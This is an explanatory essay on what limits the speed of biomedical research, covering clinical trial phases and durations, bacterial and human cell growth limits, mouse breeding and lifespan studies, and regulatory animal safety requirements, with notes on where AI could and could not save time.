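# Biological time scales and clinical trial capacity as limits on the speed of biomedical research

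## How a treatment gets from the laboratory to patients, and where the time goes

Biomedical researchers study how living bodies work and fail, and use what they learn to develop drugs, vaccines and other treatments. A new drug usually reaches patients more than ten years after researchers begin work on it. They spend much of that time waiting for cells to multiply, animals to mature, hospitals to find suitable patients, a regulator to reply, or a disease to improve or get worse. AI systems now do a growing share of the reading, design and data analysis that fills the rest. How much sooner would treatments arrive if AI supplied unlimited expert thinking?

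That depends on how much of the delay is thinking, which varies from one stage to the next.

### From cells to approval

Most drug projects start from a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that researchers suspect of driving a disease. The researchers test large numbers of compounds on cells or purified proteins and keep the ones that act on the target. Some teams instead start without a target, look for any compound that makes diseased cells or animals behave more like healthy ones, and work out the mechanism afterwards. This is called phenotypic screening. Chemists then modify the best compound, test the new versions on cells, and modify it again based on the results.

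Researchers next test compounds in animals before giving them to people, because a compound that works in a dish may never reach the diseased organ in a living body, or may damage the liver. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, a deliberately argumentative essay, estimates that all the work before the first human test takes four to seven years. Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, gives a similar estimate of five to seven years in Technology Networks' *Where AI Fits in the Future of Drug Development*, and adds that companies now claim to do it in less than two.

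Human testing comes next, in three phases. A trial's sponsor is the company or institution that runs and pays for it, and the trial sites are the hospitals and clinics that recruit, treat and monitor participants. Owl Posting points out that from this point the sponsor can change the dose, the choice of patients and the design of the trial, but not the molecule, so a flaw in the compound itself sends the project back to the laboratory.

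In Phase I, doctors give the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, and raise the dose step by step to learn what people tolerate and how the body absorbs and clears it. The IQVIA Institute (2024) found that Phase I trials average less than a year in most disease areas, with cancer, rare diseases, vaccines and dermatology as the exceptions. In Phase II, the first serious test of whether the drug works, researchers give it to patients who have the disease, commonly a few hundred at most, and settle on a dose based on the results. The time from the start of Phase II to the start of Phase III is usually two to four years.

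Phase III trials are larger, with hundreds or thousands of patients. Researchers normally assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, then compare the groups on an endpoint, the outcome the trial is designed to measure. A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement, such as a blood marker or a scan, that regulators accept as a substitute. The choice of endpoint greatly affects how long a trial runs. The IQVIA Institute found that phase III trials that began in 2019 took an average of 2.8 years from their start to the completion of the main endpoint, compared with 2.2 years for those that began in 2010. Its figures for the years just after 2019 are less reliable because many of those trials had reported only a planned end date.

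Finally, a regulator reviews the evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug about ten months after accepting it for review, and in about six months for drugs it gives priority. Regulators need more evidence when more is still uncertain, as Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi explain in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. For a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory comparison with the original can make another efficacy trial unnecessary. But a drug aimed at an Alzheimer's mechanism that nobody has tested in people needs an efficacy trial, even if the AI model that proposed it predicts with high confidence that it will work.

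Most drugs fail somewhere along this route. The success rate of a phase is the share of drugs that go on to a later one, among those that have either moved on or stopped. Aitken (2024), in *Evolution of drug development*, gives averages for 2014 to 2023 of 52% in Phase I, 39% in Phase II, 64% in Phase III and 86% at regulatory review. The overall success rate, from first human test to approval, is the product of the four. For 2023:

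0.48 × 0.39 × 0.66 × 0.87 ≈ 0.108, or 10.8%

All four numbers come from the same calendar year, so their product does not follow any actual group of drugs from beginning to end. It also varied widely, from 24.5% in 2015 to 5.9% in 2022. "About one in ten" is a fair summary, and it matters for time as well as money, because when the first promising drug for a disease fails in Phase III, patients wait through that whole programme and then through the next one.

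### The ten-year figure

Clinical development, the part of the process that tests a treatment in people, took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to the latest figures from IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials for sponsors and sells them technology and data. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), by Brian O'Dwyer, who heads IQVIA's clinical development business, gives medians of 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. The increase in 2025 reversed two years of improvement and returned the median to its previous peak, in 2022.

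*Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) measures these times from the start of Phase I to regulatory approval, and defines a programme as one drug for one disease. The figures therefore exclude the years of cell and animal work that come first. Adding Owl Posting's four to seven years for that work gives a total of 14 to 17 years, somewhat more than the 10 to 15 that Epstein and Niazi quote for getting from idea to pharmacy.

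The IQVIA Institute also measures the time from a drug's first patent or first human trial, whichever came earlier, to its launch in the United States, and the results are similar. The median for drugs launched in 2023 was 13.3 years. Of that year's 57 launches, two took less than five years and roughly a third took more than fifteen.

The year-to-year changes are less reliable than the overall level. Roland's 2025 figures gave 9.3 years for 2024, but IQVIA now gives 8.9, a revision of almost five months. Part of the 2025 slowdown also came from a change in what companies were testing. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), cancer trials are slow, and although they recruited faster than before, they made up a larger share of the trials that finished recruiting. Longer gaps between trials also contributed. The series supports the conclusion that clinical development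 takes nine or ten years and has not been getting reliably shorter.

IQVIA sells help with slow recruitment and poor coordination, the delays that O'Dwyer presents as the main opportunities, so it has a commercial interest in how people read these numbers. That is a reason for caution about how much of the ten years better management could remove, but not much of a reason to doubt the total, which is close to Owl Posting's average of 10.5 years.

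### Four kinds of time

Some of the delay comes from waiting for biological processes. A population of cells that doubles once a day needs ten days to grow about a thousandfold, and a trial that measures survival at three years has to follow its patients for three years. This time is irreducible in the sense that more thinking or more staff does not shorten it within a given experimental method, though a different method might. For example, a surrogate endpoint can replace a three-year wait with a three-month one if it predicts the outcome that patients care about.

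Waiting for patients and sites also takes time. A trial cannot finish until enough people have joined, and in 2025 the time from the first participant joining to the last was typically 16.3 months, according to Applied Clinical Trials.

Administrative waiting covers contracts with hospitals, approval by ethics committees, permission from regulators and the final review. It can also recur during a programme. If a sponsor decides to exclude a group of patients for safety reasons, it has to amend the trial's formal plan, notify the regulators, get new ethics approvals and consent forms, and retrain staff. Owl Posting estimates that this adds at least three to six months.

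The rest of the time goes to thinking and making decisions: choosing the target, designing the molecule, analysing the results and deciding whether to go on. AI should shorten this part most directly, though even here the main limit may be something other than intelligence. Owl Posting's essay includes an invented but plausible case in which a drug does well in Phase II, except that serious side effects are nearly three times as common in one subgroup. The company's scientists think the difference is noise, its regulatory staff think the FDA will disagree, its finance chief has no money for another trial, and the executive in charge calls another meeting for the next day. The writer first expected AI to be valuable in such meetings. After five conversations with people in and around the industry, he concluded that by this stage budgets, trial plans and deadlines leave so little room that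 a clever new analysis is often unwelcome. Five conversations are weak evidence, but O'Dwyer, who is far more hopeful about AI, also lists late decisions and misaligned resources among the causes of delay.

The four kinds are hard to separate in practice. Between the end of Phase II and the start of Phase III, a sponsor may analyse and debate data, consult the regulator, raise money, write the next trial plan and sign up hospitals. The IQVIA Institute records all of this as one gap, and in its 2024 analysis such gaps made up 45% of the time before regulatory submission. That figure doesn't show how much of the time went to thinking alone, which is the most that faster thinking could save directly. If thinking takes up one year of a ten-year programme, the programme would still take nine years even if thinking were instant. Better thinking could also help in other ways, mainly by sending fewer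 bad drugs into trials.

### Why slow does not have to mean few

Suppose a distillery ages its whisky for ten years. The latency of a cask, meaning the calendar time from start to result, is ten years. The distillery can still sell whisky every year, because it also filled casks nine, eight and seven years ago. Its throughput, the amount it produces per year, depends on how much it has ageing at once:

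throughput = casks in the warehouse ÷ years each cask stays there

A warehouse that holds 10,000 casks of whisky and ages each for ten years releases 1,000 casks a year. Adding a second warehouse of the same size doubles output without making any cask age faster. Ageing the whisky for only five years in the original warehouse would also double output, so ageing time does affect output when space is fixed.

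If the distiller wants to improve the recipe and can judge a change only by tasting the finished whisky, each attempt is a serial cycle, a round of experiment and learning that must finish before anyone can design the next. Four improvements, each building on the last, take forty years. More warehouses let the distiller try many recipes at once, and one may turn out good enough that the distiller can skip a step, but they don't speed up an improvement that depends on knowing how the last one tasted.

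Drug programmes run in parallel, so many new drugs can reach the market each year even though each one takes years to test. Citeline, a company that tracks the industry, counted 22,940 drugs in active development at the start of 2026, and 79 new substances reached the market in 2025, 30 of them only in China. The number of launches per year can rise even while development gets slower. Roland found that programmes have broadly become longer since 2015, yet according to the IQVIA Institute, the number of new substances launched worldwide, excluding those sold only in China, rose from an average of 48 a year in 2014–2018 to 60 a year in 2019–2023.

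Long waits for results slow research most when the work must be done in sequence. The three phases of clinical trials run in sequence because Phase II needs the safe dose from Phase I, and Phase III needs some evidence from Phase II that the drug works. Whole programmes can also depend on earlier ones. If a drug against a new target fails in Phase III, researchers may only then learn that the target was wrong, and a new drug based on that finding has to start again with cells in a dish. If a poorly understood disease takes several such rounds, the total wait could run to decades, even with thousands of other programmes under way.

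Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that a better drug is more likely to pass its trials but does not by itself make them faster, because sponsors must still recruit patients, follow them over time and satisfy regulators. The article is a reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has speculated that clinical trials will become much faster, and might take one year, as AI gets better at designing drugs.

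## How fast cells and tissues grow, and whether they can be made to grow faster

Researchers need cells to copy DNA, make proteins and test compounds years before a treatment reaches its first trial, and how long they wait depends mostly on which cells they need. *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, doubles in number about every 20 minutes under the best conditions. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh species, is the fastest-growing bacterium known that does not cause disease, and *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens* gives its doubling time as 9.4 minutes. Human cells divide about once a day, according to McCarty's 2024 essay *Levers for Biological Progress*. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* gives 17 hours for HeLa cells, a line of human cancer cells that many laboratories use because it never stops dividing. Cells taken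 directly from human tissue can take weeks to spread across a flask, and they often slow down or stop dividing after a few rounds.

Tissues take even longer to grow because their cells have to specialise as well as multiply. Turning human stem cells into nerve cells takes weeks, and growing brain organoids (small clumps of brain-like tissue) takes months.

The quoted doubling times are best cases. *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens* (Ramming, Stukenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the same rich broth, *V. natriegens* doubled in 12 minutes and *E. coli* in almost 25.

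### A week of cloning

Cloning a gene is a routine job that depends on bacterial growth. Researchers insert the gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, put the plasmid into bacteria, and let the bacteria copy it as they multiply. McCarty writes that basically all experiments in molecular biology need this step, and that it takes up to a week. Asimov Press gives a minimum of three days. A round that goes well might look like this:

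| Day | Handling | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Copy the gene, join it to the plasmid, put the plasmid into *E. coli* and spread the cells on a plate (most of the day) | Growth: colonies appear after at least 14 hours |
| Tuesday | Move one colony into liquid broth (minutes) | Growth: about 24 hours |
| Wednesday | Extract the plasmid and send it for sequencing (part of the day) | Sequencing: overnight |
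| Thursday | Check the sequence, then use the plasmid or start again | |

Bacteria are growing for at least 38 of the 72 hours between Monday morning and Thursday morning. *High-cell-density cultivation of Vibrio natriegens in a low-chloride chemically defined medium* gives a higher share of up to 90% of the time in routine jobs such as cloning, citing earlier work by Lee and colleagues. That figure comes from researchers who work on a faster-growing bacterium. Even at the lower share, thinking faster would save little time in a week like this one.

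Good judgement saves more time when something goes wrong. The cells may not take up the DNA, or the new sequence may contain a mutation, and the team has to start the cycle again. Malina, in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, describes a similar problem with a culture that isn't growing. The cause might be a badly prepared medium or an ingredient added at the wrong time, and each experiment takes days and rules out only one possibility. A researcher or an AI model that identifies the right cause first avoids several successive experiments, but the remaining one takes just as long.

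A faster-growing bacterium shortens the cycle. *Efficient natural plasmid transformation of Vibrio natriegens enables zero-capital molecular biology* (Specht, Sheppard and colleagues, 2024) describes a strain of *V. natriegens* engineered to take up plasmids from the liquid around it. A researcher who adds the plasmid at 9 a.m. has colonies to pick by 5 p.m., after 50 minutes of hands-on work. The time saved depends on when the plasmid is ready. If it is ready in the morning, the team can start the liquid culture that evening and gain a day. If they finish building it at 5 p.m., the plate sits overnight with either bacterium, so the faster one saves no time at that step. A robot that works through the night would save time regardless of when the plasmid was ready.

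*Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026), a review of *V. natriegens* as a protein producer, gives reasons why most laboratories still use *E. coli*. *V. natriegens* needs salt in its medium, which can corrode equipment and complicate purification. A microgram of plasmid DNA typically yields 100,000 to a million *V. natriegens* colonies, whereas good *E. coli* strains can give up to a billion, which matters when testing a large collection of variants. *V. natriegens* also uses more than twice as much oxygen per gram of cells, which is hard to supply in a large tank. In one two-litre test, extra oxygen produced more bacteria but not substantially more protein. Laboratories also have decades of tested procedures for *E. coli*, and a team that switches has to work many of them out again.

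### What sets the speed of a bacterium

Could biologists make *E. coli* itself grow faster? One suspect is its genome, which is 4.6 million DNA letters long. Copying begins at a single point, the origin, and proceeds in both directions at about 1,000 letters a second:

4,600,000 ÷ (2 × 1,000) = 2,300 seconds, or about 38 minutes

The cell then takes about 20 more minutes to divide, according to *Does the Nucleoid Determine Cell Dimensions in Escherichia coli?* So roughly an hour passes between the start of copying and division, and yet the population doubles every 20 minutes. The bacterium manages this by starting new rounds of copying before the earlier ones have finished. Its daughter cells begin life with chromosomes that are already partly copied. Belliveau, Chure and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth*, give a formula for the average number of origins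 in a cell:

origins = 2^(time from start of copying to division ÷ doubling time)

With 60 minutes and 20 minutes, that is 2³, or eight. Copying a genome still takes about 40 minutes, but each cell finishes a copy every 20 minutes because the rounds of copying overlap.

Ramming and colleagues tested whether the time needed to copy the genome limits how fast *V. natriegens* divides. The bacterium normally has two chromosomes and copies them at the same time. The team fused the two into one, which should lengthen copying from about 27 minutes to 43. If copying were the limit, the doubling time would have risen by about 60%. It rose only from 12 minutes 4 seconds to 12 minutes 36 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The fused strain also had more copies of the DNA near the origin, relative to the far end, than the normal strain does, which suggests that it compensated for the longer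 copying time by starting extra rounds.

A firmer limit comes from ribosomes, the molecular machines that build all of a cell's proteins. Belliveau and colleagues estimated how many molecules a growing *E. coli* cell needs for each of its main jobs, such as taking in sugar, building the cell wall and producing energy. They checked the estimates against protein counts measured at 36 growth rates. A cell can speed up nearly every job by making more of the relevant protein. Ribosomes are the exception, because only ribosomes can make the proteins in a ribosome. Doubling the number of ribosomes doubles the cell's capacity to make protein, but it also doubles the number of new ribosomes the cell has to build before it divides.

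A ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids, the units that make up proteins, and joins them together at about 15 a second. Building one therefore takes:

7,500 ÷ 15 = 500 seconds, or 8 minutes 20 seconds

A ribosome that adds 17 amino acids a second, the fastest rate that Belliveau and colleagues use, takes a little over seven minutes to make the proteins for another ribosome. *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* assumes 21 a second, which gives six minutes. By this argument, a bacterium like *E. coli* could not double in much less than six to eight minutes even if it made nothing but ribosomes.

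It has to make everything else too. Belliveau and colleagues express this as an equation:

growth rate = (r × Φ × f) ÷ L

Here r is the number of amino acids a ribosome joins per second, Φ is the share of the cell's protein in ribosomes, f is the share of ribosomes at work, and L is the number of amino acids in one ribosome. The growth rate is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the doubling time. If r is 17 and every ribosome is working, a doubling time of 20 minutes requires Φ to be about a quarter. To double in ten minutes, *E. coli* would need about half its protein in ribosomes, and the other half would have to supply what those ribosomes need.

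Ribosomes also contain RNA, which makes up about two-thirds of their mass. *E. coli* has seven sets of genes for this RNA, and each produces enough for about one ribosome a second. When the cell grows fastest, it reads these genes almost as quickly as it can. *V. natriegens* has at least 13 sets, according to Brückner and colleagues, and carries about 115,000 ribosomes when growing at full speed, compared with about 70,000 in *E. coli*. Having too few copies of the genes it uses most can therefore limit a cell's growth, even when the speed of copying DNA does not. *Genome concentration limits cell growth and modulates proteome composition in Escherichia coli* (Mäkelä, Papagiannakis and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that growth depends on how much DNA the cell has relative to its size.

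The ribosome limit on growth rate may be slightly higher than the simple calculation suggests. *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) presents a model in which existing ribosomes start making proteins for the next batch while the last one is still assembling. In the model, this overlap, which resembles that between rounds of DNA copying, lets the cell grow faster than it would if each batch had to finish before the next began.

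Attempts to make bacteria grow faster by removing DNA have gone badly so far. Researchers cut the genome of a *Mycoplasma* bacterium to half its natural size, but according to Asimov Press, the latest version takes twice as long to double as its predecessors. A German team plans to remove most of the genome of *Bacillus subtilis*, which normally doubles in 20 minutes, and expects the result to take somewhat less than an hour. Adding DNA has worked a little better. Researchers at Yonsei University in South Korea gave *E. coli* two extra origins of replication, which cut four minutes from a doubling time of about an hour. A more radical idea is to shrink the ribosome. About 27 of its 50 or so proteins are not common to all forms of life, and leaving them out would save roughly four minutes of the eight, if the ribosome still worked without them. Nobody had tried this when Asimov Press published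 its article in 2024.

McCarty is right that the 20-minute doubling time *E. coli* evolved need not be a physical limit, since *V. natriegens* doubles in half that time. Growing ten times faster, however, *E. coli* would double every two minutes, which is much less time than one ribosome takes to build another.

A dividing human cell spends about eight hours copying its DNA and roughly 15 more in the phases before and after, so even if copying were instant, each division would still take about 15 hours.

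### Why human tissue develops more slowly than mouse tissue

A mouse embryo takes about three weeks to develop and a human one nine months. Some of the difference is due to size, since a human baby is much larger, but human cells also develop more slowly in culture, where no mother or surrounding embryo can affect their pace. *Tissue tectonics and the multi-scale regulation of developmental timing* describes an experiment in which researchers turned mouse and human stem cells into nerve cells. The mouse cells switched on the genes typical of nerve cells sooner.

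Biologists have studied this difference most closely in a process called the segmentation clock. As a vertebrate embryo lengthens, it forms pairs of tissue blocks that later become vertebrae and muscles. Cells near the tail end switch certain genes on and off in a regular cycle, and one pair of blocks forms each time. The cycle lasts 30 minutes in zebrafish, 90 minutes in chickens, two hours in mice and about five hours in humans, according to *The vertebrate Embryo Clock*.

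*A stem cell zoo uncovers intracellular scaling of developmental tempo across mammals* compared the clocks of mice, rabbits, cattle, rhinoceroses, marmosets and humans, using cells grown from stem cells. The length of a beat was much more closely related to the length of embryonic development than to body weight, which did not predict it. The marmoset, a small monkey, has a beat of about six hours, while the rhinoceros has one of about four.

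The rhythm depends on a gene called *HES7*, whose protein switches the gene off. When the protein has broken down, the gene switches back on. The length of each cycle depends on how quickly the cell makes the protein, how long it takes to trim the gene's RNA copy into usable form, and how quickly it destroys the protein. *Metabolic activities are selective modulators for individual segmentation clock processes* reports that all three processes are slower in species with slower clocks, and by similar proportions. Slowing just one of them could have lengthened the cycle, so the change in all three suggests a common cause, although according to the paper each could also have changed separately.

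Metabolism may help explain why species differ in tempo, since every one of these reactions needs energy, but the evidence is mixed. *The stem cell zoo for comparative studies of developmental tempo*, a review of this work, reports that the speed of the *HES7* reactions does not follow the metabolic rate of the cells from one species to the next. But experimenters can change the length of a beat in culture by altering the activity of the electron transport chain, which generates most of a cell's energy. Both findings can be true if metabolism affects some steps of the clock but is not the reason species differ. The 2025 paper on metabolic activities is consistent with this explanation, as it describes their effects as selective.

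The pace of human development is therefore not completely fixed, but there is probably no single control that would speed up every step together. Researchers grow human tissue because it behaves like the tissue in a patient, and it may not do so if only some steps of its development are sped up.

For now, research plans have to allow for the time that cells and tissues take to grow. If an organoid needs six months to reach the stage at which a disease appears, three successive rounds of experiments take a year and a half.

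### Skipping growth, or running more of it at once

Some experiments can avoid the wait for cells to grow. In cell-free protein synthesis, researchers take the protein-making machinery out of cells and run it in a test tube, so they do not have to clone a piece of DNA, put it into a cell and wait for the cell to multiply. Someone still has to grow the cells that supply the machinery, but they can do that in bulk beforehand.

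OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that designs robot-run laboratories, combined this method with automation in a project described in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. They wanted a cheaper recipe for making a fluorescent protein, originally from jellyfish, whose green glow immediately shows how well a reaction has worked. OpenAI's GPT-5 model proposed mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston prepared and measured them. GPT-5 then took about an hour per cycle to analyse the results and design the next experiments. Over two months the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, or about 600 a day. The project cut the cost of the protein by about 40% from an earlier benchmark set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University.

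Even if there had been 50 cycles, GPT-5's analysis would have taken only about two of the roughly 60 days, so most of the time went on something else, even though the experiment had no cells to grow. The 40% figure doesn't separate the value of GPT-5's ideas from the value of testing 36,000 mixtures, because it compares the new recipe with the old benchmark rather than with what human scientists could have found using the same robots. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, and Ginkgo now sells remote access to its automated laboratory from $39 a run.

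The problem also suited the method unusually well. The glow gave a quick and unambiguous result, and the robots could test many mixtures at the same time. Robots can also tend thousands of dishes of human cells at once, but results come more slowly because the cells still divide only about once a day.

Running more dishes at once can shorten a project when the experiments would otherwise be done one after another. Suppose a team has four possible explanations for a failed culture, and each takes three days to test. Testing them all at once takes three days instead of up to 12. That works only if the team can list the explanations in advance. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing until his laboratory discovered, after six months, that a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket. To find such a leak, a robot would have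 to detect an oily film without being told to look for it.

Robots also help with research that runs in sequence but needs little thought between rounds. In directed evolution, researchers make many variants of a protein, keep the best and repeat. Malina describes a robotic system called PRANCE that carries out these rounds without time-consuming human oversight. Each round still takes time, but the next can start without waiting for someone to return to the bench.

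The cost of materials also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run at once. McCarty reported in 2024 that custom DNA cost about ten cents a letter, a price that had stopped falling in 2020, and that a single human gene cost several hundred dollars. At $300 each, 36,000 different genes would cost almost $11 million. OpenAI and Ginkgo avoided that expense because they changed the mixture around one protein without changing the protein itself.

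### Predicting the result instead of growing the cells

A model that could predict how a cell will respond would remove the wait for the experiments it replaced. McCarty describes an effort to build such a "virtual cell" by more than a hundred scientists at institutions including the Arc Institute and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. One early task was to predict how the RNA molecules in a cell would change from one moment to the next. Predicting whether a drug will harm the cell is much harder. In 2024, he wrote, nobody could reliably predict without an experiment whether a plant gene would produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

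Narrower models have already replaced some laboratory work. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, has removed the need to determine some structures by experiment. Malina, writing in 2025, wanted a similar tool for protein expression, meaning whether a particular kind of cell will make a given protein in a stable, soluble form. AlphaFold does not predict this, because expression depends on conditions inside the cell, and finding out takes weeks of cloning and testing. A non-profit called Align to Innovate is collecting data for such a model. It measures each protein's expression in several species of microbe, so that a model can learn what carries over between species, and hopes to cover more than a million proteins.

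A whole cell is harder to predict, partly because genes back each other up. *E. coli* has two genes for enzymes that make the amino acid asparagine, and according to Asimov Press, the bacterium survives the loss of either but dies without both. A model trained only on single deletions would have no direct evidence that losing both is fatal. *E. coli* has about 4,400 protein-coding genes, which makes almost ten million possible pairs, and groups of three and different growing conditions add many more combinations. The same change can also affect individuals differently. When researchers deleted the gene *Akt1* in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed normal.

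McCarty thinks the data most lacking are measurements of how cells change over time. Most current methods capture a single moment, and many destroy the cell, so researchers have to piece together a sequence of events from different cells measured at different times. Better instruments would help, but a record of how nerve cells mature over three months still takes three months to collect. Laboratories can collect thousands of such records in parallel, and researchers could then use a good model trained on them to answer many similar questions without growing new cells. When a question goes beyond the conditions in the training data, they will have to check the model's prediction in real cells. If they have used the model to narrow a hundred ideas down to three, they can test all three at once and have the results in three months.

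## How long animal studies take, and what could replace them

Before a drug reaches people, researchers test it in animals, most often mice. These experiments take longer than work on cells because the animals have to grow up, and often fall ill, before treatment can begin.

### A mouse experiment, week by week

A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and the pups can breed when they are six to eight weeks old. If they breed at eight weeks, a generation takes about 11 weeks.

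Suppose a team wants to test a drug in mice that lack a certain gene and develop a disease at six months of age, and nobody has bred such mice before. The team edits the gene in fertilised eggs and implants the embryos in a female. The edit often reaches only some of a pup's cells, so the researchers mate the edited animals with ordinary mice to get carriers, which have one altered copy of the gene in every cell. When two carriers mate, on average one pup in four inherits two altered copies.

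| Step | Weeks | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy with edited embryos | 3 | 3 |
| Edited pups grow up | 8 | 11 |
| Pregnancy after mating with ordinary mice | 3 | 14 |
| Carriers grow up | 8 | 22 |
| Pregnancy after carriers mate | 3 | 25 |
| Pups with two altered copies develop the disease | 26 | 51 |
| Treatment | 13 | 64 |
| Tissue examination and analysis | 4 | 68 |

The total is almost 16 months, assuming every mating succeeds. Even if an AI model did the entire last step instantly, the experiment would still take 64 weeks.

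The team can find a tolerable dose in ordinary mice during the 25 weeks of breeding. It can also shorten the experiment to 55 weeks by starting treatment at three months of age instead of six, but the experiment then tests whether the drug prevents the disease, not whether it treats mice that are already ill. Using more animals adds little time. A group of 40 mice with two altered copies requires about 160 pups, or 23 litters of seven, which can all be born in the same week if the laboratory has enough cages.

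If the laboratory keeps a colony in which some mice are always reaching six months of age, it can run a second round of the experiment in 17 weeks, because the mice it needs will have aged while the previous round was running. Such colonies are expensive, and they help only if the next experiment needs the same kind of mouse.

Robots cannot yet take over much of this work. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told the AI publication Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research. By the article's estimate, machines able to handle a wriggling mouse pup are years, if not decades, away.

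### Waiting for mice to die

Lifespan studies take the longest because they measure how long the animals live. Laboratory mice commonly live two to three years, so a study that starts with young adults lasts about three years.

The Interventions Testing Program, funded by the US National Institute on Aging, tests whether drugs and other compounds make mice live longer. It runs each experiment at three sites at once, in Maine, Michigan and Texas. If the sites ran the experiment one after another, confirming a result twice would take about nine years. It also uses mice of mixed ancestry, because a compound might help one inbred strain by correcting a weakness specific to that strain.

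The programme's best-known result concerns rapamycin, a drug used to suppress the immune system in transplant patients. The researchers had trouble making a form of rapamycin that would survive in mouse food, so their mice were already 600 days old when treatment began. Harrison and colleagues (2009) reported in *Rapamycin fed late in life extends lifespan in genetically heterogeneous mice* that the age by which 90% of the animals had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. The programme has since found that acarbose, a diabetes drug, lengthens life much more in males than in females, and that 17-alpha-estradiol, a form of oestrogen, lengthens it only in males. Many other compounds, including resveratrol, made no difference.

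Starting treatment late could save time. If a drug works when treatment begins at 20 months, a laboratory that already has 20-month-old mice can get most of its answer in about a year. This approach would miss any drug that works only if started earlier.

The same approach is hardly possible in longer-lived animals. Kimmel told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. Laboratory macaques can live for more than 25 years, so even a very large colony would take decades to produce its first full set of results.

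### Which safety studies hold up human trials

Sponsors also have to show that a drug is safe enough to give to people. Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a common set of animal studies through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the main document as *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (2009). For most drugs, sponsors test toxicity in a rodent, usually a rat, and in a second species such as a dog or monkey. The animals generally must take the drug for at least as long as the people in the next trial will, up to a maximum.

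| Animal study | Length of dosing | When the result is due |
|---|---|---|
| Short toxicity studies | At least 2 weeks in both species | Before a first human trial of up to 2 weeks |
| Medium toxicity studies | As long as the planned trial | Before a trial of between 2 weeks and 6 months |
| Chronic toxicity studies | 6 months in rodents, 9 months in other species (the EU accepts 6) | Before people take the drug for more than 6 months |
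| Cancer study in rats | 2 years | With the application for approval |

Only the short studies have to be finished before the first human trial. Two weeks of dosing, plus the time to make the drug, choose doses and examine tissues, accounts for very little of the four to seven years that Owl Posting estimated for work before human testing. Sponsors can get some human data with even less animal work. A single-dose study in one species can be enough for a trial in which each person receives no more than 100 micrograms in total, which is far too little to treat a disease. Such a trial can show where a drug goes in the body, but not whether it helps.

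The chronic studies take longer but can usually run alongside human trials. A sponsor could start the nine-month study on the day the first volunteer takes the drug. Phase I averages less than a year, and a Phase II trial that treats patients for three months needs only three months of animal dosing. The chronic results aren't due until a later trial treats people for more than six months, which is often not until Phase III, two to four years after Phase II began. For some drugs, the rules allow a long trial to start with three months of data from both species if the chronic results arrive before any participant has taken the drug for more than three months.

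Overlapping the chronic animal study with Phase I risks wasting money, however, because about half of drugs fail in Phase I. A small company may therefore wait for the Phase I result before ordering the study. If its Phase II trial has to treat patients for a year, as can happen with slow diseases, patients then have to wait for the animal study.

The two-year cancer study is mainly for drugs that people will take for a long time. It does not delay any trial unless there is a serious reason to suspect a cancer risk. For some serious diseases, sponsors can finish it after approval.

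Since 2022, sponsors have also had a way to avoid the rat study. EMA's *ICH guideline S1B(R1) on testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (2022) lists six kinds of evidence for them to assess:

- what the drug's target does in the body
- whether the drug also acts on other targets
- tissue changes in earlier animal studies, especially the six-month rat study
- signs that it disturbs hormones
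- damage to DNA
- effects on the immune system

The sponsor can propose skipping the rat study if this evidence shows that the drug is unlikely to cause cancer in people. The sponsor can also propose skipping it if the evidence shows that the drug probably will cause cancer, since two more years of testing would add nothing. If the evidence leaves the risk uncertain, the rat study is still recommended.

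Regulators tested this approach on 45 compounds by collecting assessments before anyone knew the results of the rat studies, and concluded that such an assessment could replace the rat study for some drugs. Sponsors should normally still run a cancer study in mice, preferably one that takes about six months in animals engineered to develop tumours quickly.

Skipping the rat study saves many animals but often little time. According to the *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity* (2023), sponsors generally have the knowledge they need for the assessment at the end of Phase II. A sponsor that starts the rat study then will finish dosing two years later, while an average Phase III trial takes 2.8 years to reach its main endpoint. The waiver speeds up approval only when Phase III is unusually quick or the sponsor would have started the rat study late.

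### The supply of monkeys

Antibody drugs put the most pressure on the supply of research animals. An antibody is a large protein that attaches to a specific target. Most antibody drugs have an effect only in humans and other primates, so researchers usually test them in monkeys.

According to the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), a typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys, at prices that now reach $50,000 each. The bill would be at most:

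144 × $50,000 = $7.2 million

That is about 1% of the cost of developing such a drug, which the FDA puts at $650 million to $750 million. Neither input is very reliable. The number of animals comes from a 2009 paper. The price comes from an online calculator run by Emulate, which sells an alternative to animal testing and so benefits if monkeys look expensive.

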